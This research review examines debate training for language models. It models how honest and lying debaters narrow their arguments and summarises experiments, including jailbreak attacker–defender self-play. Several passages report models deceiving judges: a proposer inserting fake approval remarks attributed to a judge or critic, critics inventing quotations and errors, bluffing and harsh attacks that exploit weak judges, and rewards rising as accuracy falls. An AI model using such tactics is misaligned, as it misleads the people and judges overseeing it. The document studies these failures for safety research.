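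Under free choice, equally bad lies also become rare together, and their proportions even out as they do. For example, if two lies have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and both have an advantage of −0.5, the equation from Sinha and colleagues gives −0.15 + 0.05 = −0.10, so the probability of the more common lie falls faster. Under assigned sides, equally bad lies keep whatever proportions they had.

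In a section headed "No one is forced to lie", Irving and colleagues deliberately let debaters choose which side to argue. No debater earns a reward simply for fooling the judge, which matters because a developer may not want to train a model to deceive. However, free choice gives the honest side less practice against lies. Assigning sides keeps lies in the debates, but it also trains a model to argue for false claims.

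Training can make a debater honest even when it is told to lie. In one set of runs, Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give a wrong final answer. At first it did, with unexplained leaps and careless omissions, and it sometimes revealed that it was supposed to be wrong. By late in training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching a peak accuracy similar to that of a proposer without the instruction. The researchers suspect that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. As a result, deliberate errors largely disappear from the critic's training.

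The proposer still gives some wrong answers because some problems are too hard for it. Even at its best, it is wrong in roughly one debate out of four. These honest mistakes give the critic regular practice at finding algebra slips, but much less practice at spotting an invented theorem or a misquoted problem. The critic also still earns more reward when the judge rejects a correct answer, so giving the proposer free choice doesn't stop the critic from lying.

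We can learn little from these runs about prompts the model hasn't trained on. The proposer learned to ignore one instruction because training penalized it for obeying. Kenton and colleagues call the instruction a relatively mild test and leave to later work any deception that a model has learned by itself.

### Evidence from attackers and defenders

No experiment described so far tracks which lies a debater drops and then tests the other debater on them. The closest measured case comes from safety training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, a method in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to try to make the defender respond badly, and the defender replies. A separate classifier labels whether the reply is harmful and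 whether it is a refusal.

The attacker wins if the defender produces something harmful. Half of the original requests are harmless, and on those the attacker wins if the defender refuses, so the defender can't succeed by refusing everything. Each role reasons in private before it writes. Liu and colleagues trained five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. They compared co-training with training only the attacker against a fixed defender, and with training only the defender on a fixed set of attacks.

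The attacker that faced a fixed defender converged on a few patterns of attack, even though its starting requests were varied. When another model sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics, one tactic accounted for 86.3% of them. With co-training, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The effective number of tactics, which counts common tactics more heavily than rare ones, was 4.6 with co-training and 1.9 without. The co-trained attacks were also 17.8% more diverse by a measure based on similarity of meaning.

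Defenders that learned from fixed attacks quickly became almost perfect in training, but did worse on other tests. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training for both trained versions also included ordinary conversations, to keep their general abilities.

| Test | Before training | Trained on fixed attacks | Co-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
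| WildJailbreak, disguised requests | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest, disguised requests | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench, disguised requests | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN, disguised requests | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| WildGuardTest, plain requests | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench, plain requests | 5.6% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The two kinds of training gave almost the same result on plain requests. The gaps were largest on disguised requests, which differed from what the defender was used to. Liu and colleagues conclude that co-training makes defenders more robust than training on fixed attacks does. They report an average improvement of 17.3% across 11 safety benchmarks for this model, although one disguised set in the table shows no advantage. We would expect roughly this pattern from lies a debater had not met, with near-perfect results in training and failures on attacks that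 training left out.

The attacker's narrowing fits debate less well. It narrowed while it was winning, because a fixed defender never learned to stop the attack it used most. Debate trains both sides, so the attacker trained alongside its defender is the better comparison. Its attacks stayed varied even as its success rate fell, which counts against the view that a losing liar must narrow. As long as some attacks still work better than others, a defender that keeps learning can keep pushing the attacker towards new ones.

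But co-training alone didn't guarantee variety. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning, the co-trained attacker was the least diverse of all, below even the one that faced a fixed defender. The attacker also started from a different request each time and earned a reward for keeping the request's original purpose, which may have helped keep its attacks varied. A lying debater might have neither advantage if its questions are alike and its reward depends only on the verdict.

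Even co-trained defenders had trouble with attackers they hadn't trained against. Against an automated attacker that plans over several turns, the 14-billion-parameter model's failure rate fell only from 76% to 66%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 88% to 80%. The success rate of a simpler attacker, which refines a single message, halved against the larger model, from 21.8% to 10.8%. Another model can therefore use attacks that self-play didn't prepare the defender for. This is one way that a lie that the honest debater hasn't learned to answer could return in debate.

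Refusing a harmful request differs from rebutting a false argument, though, which affects how far the numbers apply to debate. A defender can refuse many different attacks with much the same reply, without explaining how they work, while an honest debater has to find the particular flaw in each lie and make a weaker judge see it. Practice against one attack may therefore help against other attacks more than practice against one lie helps against other lies. If so, the gap between narrow and varied training could be wider in debate than it was for these defenders.

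## What goes wrong when the honest debater narrows?

The honest debater usually sees a lie before it replies, so narrowing matters when it reduces the replies the debater can give to that particular lie. Lies that it can no longer refute earn rewards, and a model that can choose its own answer may start choosing the false one.

### How a stock reply lets lies win

Suppose the lying debater in the ring-road debate uses the misleading comparison 60% of the time, the invented quotation 30% and the wrong division 10%. The honest debater could learn a different reply to each. But the reply to the comparison, listing the crash counts of earlier years, wins most often, and it can displace the rarer replies, much as the key displaced the hammer in the puzzle experiments. In the extreme case, the honest debater answers every lie with that list.

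If the honest debater wins only when its refutation works, it now wins 60% of its debates. The lying debater is learning too, so this rate, which might be tolerable if the mix of lies stayed the same, doesn't last. The gradient from the earlier model is −0.24 for the comparison, +0.18 for the quotation and +0.06 for the division. With a learning rate of 0.025 and an honest debater that always gives its stock reply, the comparison falls from 60% of lies to 10% in about 340 debates, and to 1% in about 2,400. The honest debater's win rate falls with it, because the comparison is the only lie it can beat.

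In some formats the honest debater has to speak before it hears the lie. In Arnesen and colleagues' short-story debates, only the second speech could respond to the other side. In Kenton and colleagues' main format, the critic speaks last. When the proposer's solution is correct, the proposer is the honest debater, and it can't answer a false objection. It can only write a solution that leaves little to object to.

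### When the false answer earns more

If the format assigns the sides, an unrefuted lie makes the honest debater win less often and changes which lies are common. If a debater can choose its answer, an unrefuted lie can also change which answer the model outputs as true.

Suppose that in Irving and colleagues' original format, a true answer earns 0.5 against another true answer. A false answer backed by the wrong division earns 1, because the opponent never redoes the division. At the same learning rate, a model that starts by giving the false answer in 1% of debates gives it in half of them after about 4,300 debates, assuming the opponent keeps telling the truth and never improves its reply.

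In self-play the opponent is a copy of the debater, so both give the false answer more often, and fewer debates have anyone arguing for the truth. If each copy independently gives the false answer 95% of the time, only 9.5% of debates set a true answer against a false one. The honest debater therefore gets less practice at refuting the lie as the lie becomes more common.

In the notation of the earlier model, a false answer pays better when

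1 − b − D × s > the reward for a true answer

A single lie family with a low enough s makes the honest debater vulnerable, because the lying debater picks which lie to tell. An honest debater that refutes 99% of invented quotations and misleading comparisons is still vulnerable to false sums if it never checks them.

When there is a critic, the right-hand side can fall too. If the critic learns to make harsh, unfounded critiques, as critics have done in training, correct answers lose votes. If correct answers keep only 80% of the votes, with b = 0 and D = 1, a lie earns more reward than the truth when the critic refutes it less than 20% of the time.

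In the limiting case, the proposer faces no refutation. Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic, and its reward kept rising after its accuracy on held-out problems had begun to fall. They also ran preliminary experiments with critics that stayed fixed while the proposer trained. The results were similar to having no critic, or worse, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. The proposer may have learned which errors a fixed critic misses, though they did not report which errors the critics missed.

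*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) also found that training against a language-model judge raised the judge's approval without raising accuracy. After one round of training, judges from three model families all accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before. Of these, 117 had not previously been accepted by any of the three. The effect was weaker with a stricter judge, which initially accepted 13% of wrong answers, than with a more lenient one, which accepted 65%. The models were solving problems for a judge rather than debating, so the study shows what happens when false claims earn approval, but not how often a narrowed opponent would leave them unchallenged.

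### Why more debates may not help

Under GRPO, the honest debater often can't learn from its defeats, because a group of replies that all lose gives no training signal. Its prompt includes the lie, so all the replies in a group answer the same lie and can easily all fail.

With 16 replies per group and s = 0.05, there is a 44% chance that all 16 lose. That chance rises to 92% at s = 0.005 and 99.9% at s = 0.00005. In the last case, the honest debater learns something about the lie from only about one group in 1,250.

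One success goes a long way when it does come. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that for win-or-lose rewards, the strength of the learning signal from a group of G replies with k wins is

√(k × (G − k)) / G

For 16 replies, the signal is 0.50 when half of them win, 0.24 when one wins, and zero when none does. A single working refutation therefore produces nearly half the maximum signal, but only if the model samples it.

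The lying debater doesn't have this problem, because the 16 speeches in its group all argue for the same false position but can tell different lies. If four speeches tell the unrefuted lie and win, and the other twelve tell refuted lies and lose, the signal is 0.43. The same run can therefore teach the lying debater to tell the unrefuted lie without teaching the honest debater how to answer it.

Groups in which every sample loses are common in practice. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that with 16 answers per question, nearly 45% of groups were entirely wrong early in training and about 35% still were at the end. The match with the 44% above is a coincidence, since the measured figure averages over easy and hard questions. But the 35% figure shows that such groups can still be common after a long training run.

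Some training methods discard groups of responses that all receive the same reward and sample new prompts instead. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes this method for problems with checkable answers, where it stops easy and impossible questions from diluting each update. In debate, it would discard the exchanges in which the honest debater has no answer, and training would continue on the lies the honest debater can already refute at least some of the time.

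The same paper notes that if the run has a KL penalty, the penalty still acts on a group with equal rewards. This could help an honest debater that started with a working refutation and lost it in training, but not one that never had a refutation.

The signal goes missing because replies are scored against others in their group, and other scoring rules avoid this. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) scores every success +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the rest of the group. When every reply in a group loses, training pushes the model away from all of them. The paper proves that, for small steps, this raises the chance that at least one reply in a group will succeed.

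A badly narrowed debater gains little, because the expected push is proportional to the gradient of s. In our model that gradient is s × (1 − s), which is close to zero at s = 0.00005. If the debater moves away from its stock reply, it will mostly move to other replies that don't work either.

It isn't clear how far this applies to the runs of Kenton and colleagues. They sample several replies to one fixed earlier turn, so each group of critiques answers the same solution. But their training algorithm is proprietary, and each reward is an average of eight votes, so replies that all fail can still score differently. Those differences aren't always useful. If none of 16 critiques finds the flaw but one gets a stray vote, the algorithm may reinforce whatever wording got that vote.

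### Can the lying debater's attacks repair the gap?

When a lie wins, the lying debater learns to tell it more often, which gives the honest debater more practice against it. In many cases this should correct the failure.

The table gives the earlier model's estimates of how many debates the honest debater needs before it refutes a lie half the time, using the plain policy gradient and the same learning rate of 0.025.

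| Starting chance of a working refutation | Lie told in 10% of debates | Lie told in every debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 9,900 | 990 |
| 0.5% | 84,000 | 8,400 |
| 0.005% | 8.0 million | 800,000 |

Here the extra practice makes learning at most ten times as fast, because a lie can at most appear in every debate. If it does, the honest debater recovers within the run of 10,000 debates used earlier, provided its starting chance is at least 0.4%. At 0.005%, the run ends long before the extra practice has any effect.

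In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied the extreme case, in which the model never samples a correct answer. They trained models to search for paths in graphs and tried several methods that should make rare successes easier to find or learn from, including rewards for intermediate steps, incentives for diversity and better ways of assigning credit. None of these methods worked when the starting model never produced a correct answer. Adding easier problems to the training set did work, with no change to the algorithm.

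Partial credit for each test passed worked better in the programming runs of *RL Grokking Recipe*. Partial credit alone soon stopped helping, but after the reward switched to passing every test, the model went on to solve nearly all of the tasks. This is probably because a program that fails overall can still pass some of its tests. An honest debater would be in a similar position if a half-right refutation won a few votes. If the judge ignores everything short of a full refutation, the debater's position is closer to the graph-search case.

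How quickly the correction happens also depends on the judge, since learning time is proportional to 1/D. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found in 2026 that a critic with a blind spot on one topic took longer to overcome it under weaker judges.

Theory gives no general guarantee that the correction will succeed. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that most earlier theory analyses debaters that already know how the judge decides, and they instead study debaters that have to work this out from the verdicts. An honest debater may have a winning strategy but no way to find it. The paper constructs cases in which opposing debaters can't learn the right answers at all, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

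Lechner and colleagues also find that wrong verdicts in debate can cause many more mistakes than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning, where a learner sees a label after each prediction. There, k wrong labels lead to roughly k mistakes, plus terms that matter less as k grows. In debate, they construct cases where a learner makes d mistakes under a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. These are worst cases, so we can't infer from them how often real training behaves this way.

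Even a successful correction may not last. If the honest debater drops its list of crash counts and starts answering everything by checking quotations, it has only replaced one stock reply with another, and the lying debater starts winning with the misleading comparison again. To break this cycle, the honest debater has to learn to fit its reply to the lie.

### Would a warning be enough?

So far we have assumed that the honest debater needs a specific refutation. Perhaps it only has to warn the judge that an answer is wrong, and the judge can find the flaw. If so, an honest debater that always gave the same warning would still be able to counter every lie.

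Some early evidence supported this. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that explicit refutation affected the judge's decisions. The judge was right 77% of the time with debate, and 75% when it read speeches for both answers but neither side could see the other's to refute it. Debates with one speech per side, which also leave no room for a reply, gave the judge the same accuracy as debates with two.

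The researchers could not tell whether the debaters refuted badly or the judge ignored good refutations. The debaters were also small by current standards, at 8 billion parameters. The judge could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, so an opening speech could supply decisive evidence without refuting anything. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words as before.

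Newer models give a similar result. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) tested debate, without training, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a copy of it acted as the critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this with a version that had no critic. Macro-F1 measured how well the judge sorted correct from incorrect solutions, weighting both kinds equally.

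| Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B was only 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. On the three pairings that benefited, nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening. Removing the later speeches made no measurable difference, and the judge reached the same verdict without them in 94% to 99% of cases.

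But these openings often included specific evidence as well as a warning. A critic might trace the program on chosen inputs, or point to a training example that contradicted the proposed rule. In one debate about building a tree with n nodes, the critic argued that the program accepted impossible totals, because the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge then tried its own test with three nodes and a total of 3, and found that the program built a tree with a total of 5. Without the critic, the judge had gone through the sample inputs and passed the program.

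The critics' objections were also informative because the critics were free to agree. The Qwen3.5-122B critic objected to 73% of incorrect solutions and 5% of correct ones, so 85% of its objections were right. If it had objected to every solution, only 26% would have been right, because 26% of the solutions were incorrect. A critic whose reward rises whenever the judge rejects an answer has a reason to object every time. In debates with assigned sides, each debater always claims that the other is wrong, so the judge learns nothing from the claim alone.

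Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Even then, critics accepted between 22% and 53% of the incorrect solutions across the five pairings, and so gave the judge no warning about them. In most of the cases reviewed, the critic had adopted the proposer's framing of the problem without checking it.

The judge also has to act on the warning. On the three pairings that benefited, the judge did its own checking in at least 91% of its correct verdicts in full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% when it heard only the proposer, but in 31% when a critic spoke too. It seems to have treated the critic's argument as something else to summarise. In one debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the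 program with 99% confidence. Another AI model labelled from transcripts whether the judge had done its own checking, and no human reviewed the labels, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact percentages.

The objection is therefore strongest when the judge could find the flaw alone but wouldn't have looked for it. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge needed less help. Kenton and colleagues instead weakened their judge by preventing it from reasoning privately or writing more than fifty words. Giving the proposer a rebuttal made this judge's verdicts more reliable but made no difference to the standard judge. Elasky and colleagues measured only how well judges label answers, so their result doesn't show whether a debater that relies on warnings would stay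 effective while an opponent trained against it.

In the ring-road debate, a warning might be enough for the wrong division, because the judge has both numbers and can redo it. A warning isn't enough for the invented quotation, because only the debaters can check the council's records. It also isn't enough for the misleading comparison, where both crash counts are genuine and the flaw is in the years left out, or for a long technical argument with one bad step that the judge lacks the skill to find.

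The honest debater could rebut the comparison in advance by giving the earlier crash counts in its opening speech. It can't do that for the invented quotation, because it would have to guess which sentence the lying debater would make up.

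## What have debate training runs shown about each side?

Three teams published experiments in 2026 that trained language models to debate, and a fourth imitated training by selecting the most persuasive arguments. Liu and colleagues had counted attacks on safety-trained models by family, but none of these four teams counted lies or refutations that way, so none measured a debater's repertoire directly. The researchers did read samples of the debates, and their descriptions suggest that critics came to rely on a few kinds of attack. We know less about how the range of false answers changed.

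### False answers with and without a critic

The most detailed evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their proposer and critic were the same model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for secondary-school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them on its own. The debaters' model solved slightly fewer at first but soon solved more.

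The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training the same proposer. In one, the judge scored each solution without a critic's input. In the other, the reward came from the true answers, which gives a rough upper bound on performance.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, after hearing a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
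| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the other two, a gain of only 2 percentage points. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They think it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic and fell without one. On questions with no known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

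When trained without a critic, the proposer learned to insert approving remarks written as if they came from the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. Given that the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer wrongly assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. The secretary might have typed it already, or might receive it only after typing some of the others. The proposer then added "Bob can't find flaws", though no Bob took part, and the judge accepted the answer.

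This shows how far a trick can spread when nobody challenges it. It doesn't show that the proposer's other tricks disappeared, since one solution can contain several. The proposer also used confident language, took shortcuts and declared problems flawed.

With a critic, the late-stage proposer didn't impersonate anyone, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic had therefore probably seen little or no impersonation. Kenton and colleagues did not report testing their trained critic on solutions from the runs without a critic, so we don't know how well it would have handled them. Impersonation should be easy to refute, because the critic only has to say that the remarks aren't its own, but an unfamiliar kind of mathematical shortcut could be much harder.

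Another of their experiments suggests that the lying debater needs less variety than the honest one. The researchers repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. A proposer that learned from true answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems, but the gap in reward was smaller for a proposer that learned from the judge. Their explanation is that a weakness in the judge may be the same on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, a lying debater could win on many problems with a few tricks aimed at the judge, while the honest debater would still have to find the particular mistake in each solution.

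The researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient to track how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones. The coefficient is 1 when every verdict is correct and about 0 when the verdicts are no better than chance. It fell steadily without a critic but held up much longer with one.

This is good evidence that debate protected the judge overall, but the coefficient pools every kind of false answer. Suppose a judge accepts 675 of 750 correct solutions and rejects 200 of 250 wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.68. Ten of the wrong solutions share a flaw, and the judge rejects eight of them because the critic points it out. If the critic stops pointing out the flaw and the judge then accepts all ten, the coefficient falls only to 0.65. On a noisy training curve, we could easily miss that the critic no longer refutes a whole type of wrong solution.

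### What the critic learned to say

Late in training, the critic in these runs had two main strategies. It pointed out steps the proposer really had skipped or claims the proposer had not justified, and the judge found these criticisms convincing. It also quibbled about the wording of the problem, for instance by asking whether "numbers" meant real or complex numbers. Quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

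Two published transcripts show the critic in each of its roles. In the one where the critic was the honest debater, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers, and it based its answer on a value that seemed to be the lowest allowed. The critic correctly replied that no three positive numbers could produce that value. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed, and rejected the answer.

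In the other, the proposer correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence. The critic falsely accused it of contradicting itself in a special case, and the judge checked the case and dismissed the charge. This lie sounds like the critic's refutation in the first example. In both, the critic claims to have found a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from its instructions.

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. The researchers tried instructing it either to confirm correct solutions or to give the strongest evidence against every solution. Both instructions led to the same behaviour because the reward outweighed them.

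Conceding a wrong answer leaves a lie unchallenged, so a critic that concedes less in those cases is a better honest debater. But if it also stops conceding right answers, it has started to lie.

In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues defend this design. They plan to keep only the proposer's first answer after training, so they mostly don't mind what the critic does as long as it makes that answer more accurate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt. This is probably why they tracked the proposer's accuracy and the judge's verdicts closely but did not count the kinds of refutation the critic could still produce. That count would matter more to a developer who wanted to keep using the critic as a check after training.

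### Limiting the critic

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic's speeches grew longer until it won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favour longer critiques, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to how far it went over. Training was stable and reached similar accuracy at all three limits, though at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated.

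The limit can rule out some refutations. A debater in the ring-road example could list four years of crash counts in far fewer than 50 words, but explaining one bad step in a long proof may take several hundred. If the judge needs the long version, the critic has no working refutation under the limit, even if it has found the exact error. Kenton and colleagues suspect that limits on the critic may also block some substantive critiques, so that the judge misses subtle flaws. Families of lies with long refutations would be most likely to benefit.

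A smaller experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work with a similar set-up, let the critic say more. Its debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and its main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They debated the harder problems from a standard collection of competition mathematics, in turns of up to several hundred words. The critic learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it was correct. In a version with four turns, the critic often began by agreeing with the proposer, then attacked the solution in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct proposals. The same thing happened with a stronger judge, but more slowly.

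The proposer's accuracy still kept rising, which is possible because training compares answers with each other. If a judge accepts 20% of correct answers and only 5% of wrong ones, a correct answer usually loses but still earns four times as much reward on average. With the weak judge, accuracy ended up between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained on true answers. But these results come from a single random seed, so we can't tell how much of the difference was luck.

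A harsh attack that reliably works is bad for the honest debater to learn, because it beats wrong answers without exposing the flaw and so leaves the critic little to gain from finding a real refutation. Suppose the harsh attack wins 95% of debates about wrong answers and a working refutation wins all of them. In the earlier model, b is then 0.95 and D is 0.05, so the critic takes 20 times as long to learn a refutation as it would if nothing else won. The critic could lose its refutations while its win rate stays high.

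Kenton and colleagues say the Qwen model could already solve and assess most of its problems before training. They think this led the other team to weaken it by restricting its reasoning. That may explain part of the difference between the two projects, but not all of it, because Kenton and colleagues' own critic also dominated when they didn't limit the length of its output. They now think debate training produces a critic that exploits the judge by default, unless the designers restrict it.

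### A weaker judge makes the critic bluff

The clearest description of a narrow honest debater comes from runs in which Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning and reply length. The critic then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, often with capital letters for emphasis. Nearly all of its valid critiques concerned copying mistakes, such as a number that changed between the problem and the solution.

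A judge can spot a copying mistake by comparing two lines, but following an objection to a faulty proof may take real mathematical work. The critic may have stuck to copying mistakes because a weak judge rewarded little else. In the earlier model, this would mean D was close to zero for most families of lies. The critic might still have been able to make other refutations but dropped them because they didn't win, or it might never have tried them.

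A proposer with a correct answer couldn't refute these bluffs, because the critic had the last word. When the researchers gave the proposer a rebuttal, it could point out a bluff, and the judge went back to checking mathematical details. The rebuttals also contained accusations and words in all capitals. In one published debate, the critic urged the judge to check the proposer's calculus carefully but didn't name an error. The proposer explained why the calculation was standard, and the judge accepted its correct answer.

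The researchers also told some critics to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. These critics kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the weakened judge kept believing them, whereas a proposer given the equivalent instruction had learned to ignore it. A critic can earn reward by lying whenever the proposer is right, so training did little to discourage it. The proposer's accuracy rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic, but the judge's verdicts were worse.

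### Why the critic stopped improving

Kenton and colleagues played debaters against slightly earlier and later versions of their opponents. The critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training, while the proposer kept improving until about 40%. The critic could have levelled off early because it had narrowed, or because it had already found every error it was able to find.

In a side experiment, the researchers trained only the critic. It learned to recognise wrong solutions but was slow to learn to persuade the judge, so the difficulty probably lay more in persuasion than in recognising errors.

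But a critic might detect that an answer is wrong without being able to refute it. It could solve the problem itself, notice that its answer differs, and still not find the step where the proposer went wrong. The task also differed from ordinary debate, because the critic had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how many kinds of error the critic could explain.

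Keeping training stable with two players may also have slowed the critic's learning. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate than for training the proposer alone, and only about half of each batch trained the critic. If their algorithm behaved like plain policy gradient, the lower rate alone would mean that a rare refutation took four times as many debates to learn.

### Selecting critiques instead of training a critic

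Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated debate training in 2026 without changing any model's weights. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. The full set takes more than 52,000 model calls and costs about $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange with a single word, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the score.

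They then used best-of-N selection to strengthen the critic, considering what would happen if it wrote several critiques and always used the one that lowered the judge's score most. They scored each solution against this stronger critic and used the same method to choose the solutions that scored best. Selection narrows a debater quickly. If we draw ten critiques at random from a pool and keep the most damaging, the one we keep comes from the most damaging fifth of the pool 89% of the time.

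The main tests covered 28 questions in programming, formal mathematical proof and visual puzzles. On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more persuasive and less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this. But choosing the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference to average accuracy in any of the three areas. Arcadia Alignment treats this result as inconclusive because the estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger, and the questions may have been too easy for a better critic to matter.

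Results differed between questions in ways the averages don't show. On five of the ten programming questions, selecting the critic's best attempts helped, because some of its critiques found an input on which the program failed and others didn't. On one question it hurt, because even the strongest critiques found no failing input and selection favoured arguments that were persuasive for other reasons. Similarly, more pressure to win doesn't help an honest debater if none of the arguments it can produce is a working refutation.

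In one of the five successes, the strong critique was right that the program fails but made a mistake in its own calculation. The program had to compute how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point in a network, and it used a formula that fitted a single example. For a walk starting at a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also got 6 and found no error, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The strong critique got 4 and called the formula wrong, and the judge's score dropped to zero. The correct value is 5, made up of one step to the first neighbour, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other, but a judge limited to one word was unlikely to notice the strong critique's mistake.

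A follow-up comment on the post by Arcadia Alignment distinguishes between averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques of a solution and looking for the single most damaging critique. Averaging had a large effect, while looking for the most damaging critique added very little except on the programming questions with rebuttals. If this holds up in training, it is a reason to keep critics varied, because the judge would learn little more from fifty critiques that make the same point than from one.

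These results seem to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that a critic must train alongside the proposer, but best-of-N puts very different pressure on the proposer than training does. Best-of-N picks among answers to one question without changing the model, so the proposer can't learn a successful trick and reuse it on the next question. Over a long training run the proposer can learn the trick, and a fixed critic never learns to answer it. Best-of-N can also show which arguments training would favour at first, but it can't show a debater forgetting the others, because the model doesn't change.

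### Small models that barely learned

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested a more complicated format called prover-estimator debate. A prover defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then breaks down the claim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and the two repeat this until an independent checker settles the last claim. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed the format in 2025 to stop a lying debater from hiding a flaw in a step that is too hard to check.

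Guan and Hou used multiple-choice questions about long passages. In their main runs, the prover and estimator were 1-billion-parameter Llama models with separate weights, and the checker was a much stronger commercial model. They updated the estimator after every round of debates, using the checker's verdicts as labels, and the prover every fifth round, using GRPO with a KL penalty. Runs lasted up to 100 rounds, so the prover had at most about 20 updates.

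Neither side clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models went no better, and the 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator answered close to 50% every time.

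The prover in Guan and Hou's paper hardly changed during training. Its distance from the model it started from stayed almost flat, and Guan and Hou say that a prover with no training would probably have behaved much the same. The abstract describes agents that converge on degenerate strategies, which sounds like narrowing, but the measurements suggest that the play was uninformative because the models were bad at the game from the start and didn't get better.

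They conclude that gradient-based training can't learn from the incentives in the theory, and that the problem is structural rather than one of scale. Their experiment can't settle this, because they also list small models, short debates and little control over the quality of the claims among the likely causes, and the checker's verdicts were noisy. With only three debates per question, an argument that the prover finds 5% of the time would be missing from all three 86% of the time. They also didn't track hidden flaws, so we can learn almost nothing from the results about the range of lies or refutations.

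### Indirect signs of narrowing

Several of the reported results would make sense if one side had narrowed, but each has at least one other plausible explanation.

| Reported result | What it may indicate | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The critic of Kenton and colleagues had two main strategies late in training | The honest debater lost other refutations | Each strategy is broad and could cover many kinds of error, and there is no matching count from early in training |
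| With a weakened judge, its valid critiques were nearly all about copying mistakes | The honest debater kept one family of refutations | The judge couldn't follow other refutations, or the critic never had them |
| The Qwen critic condemned every proposal harshly | The critic narrowed in both of its roles | The tone became uniform while the specific objections still varied |
| The proposer didn't impersonate the judge when it faced a critic | A lie dropped out of training | The proposer never started using it |
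| The critic stopped improving before the proposer did | The honest debater ran out of new refutations | The judge was hard to persuade, or the remaining errors were too hard to find |
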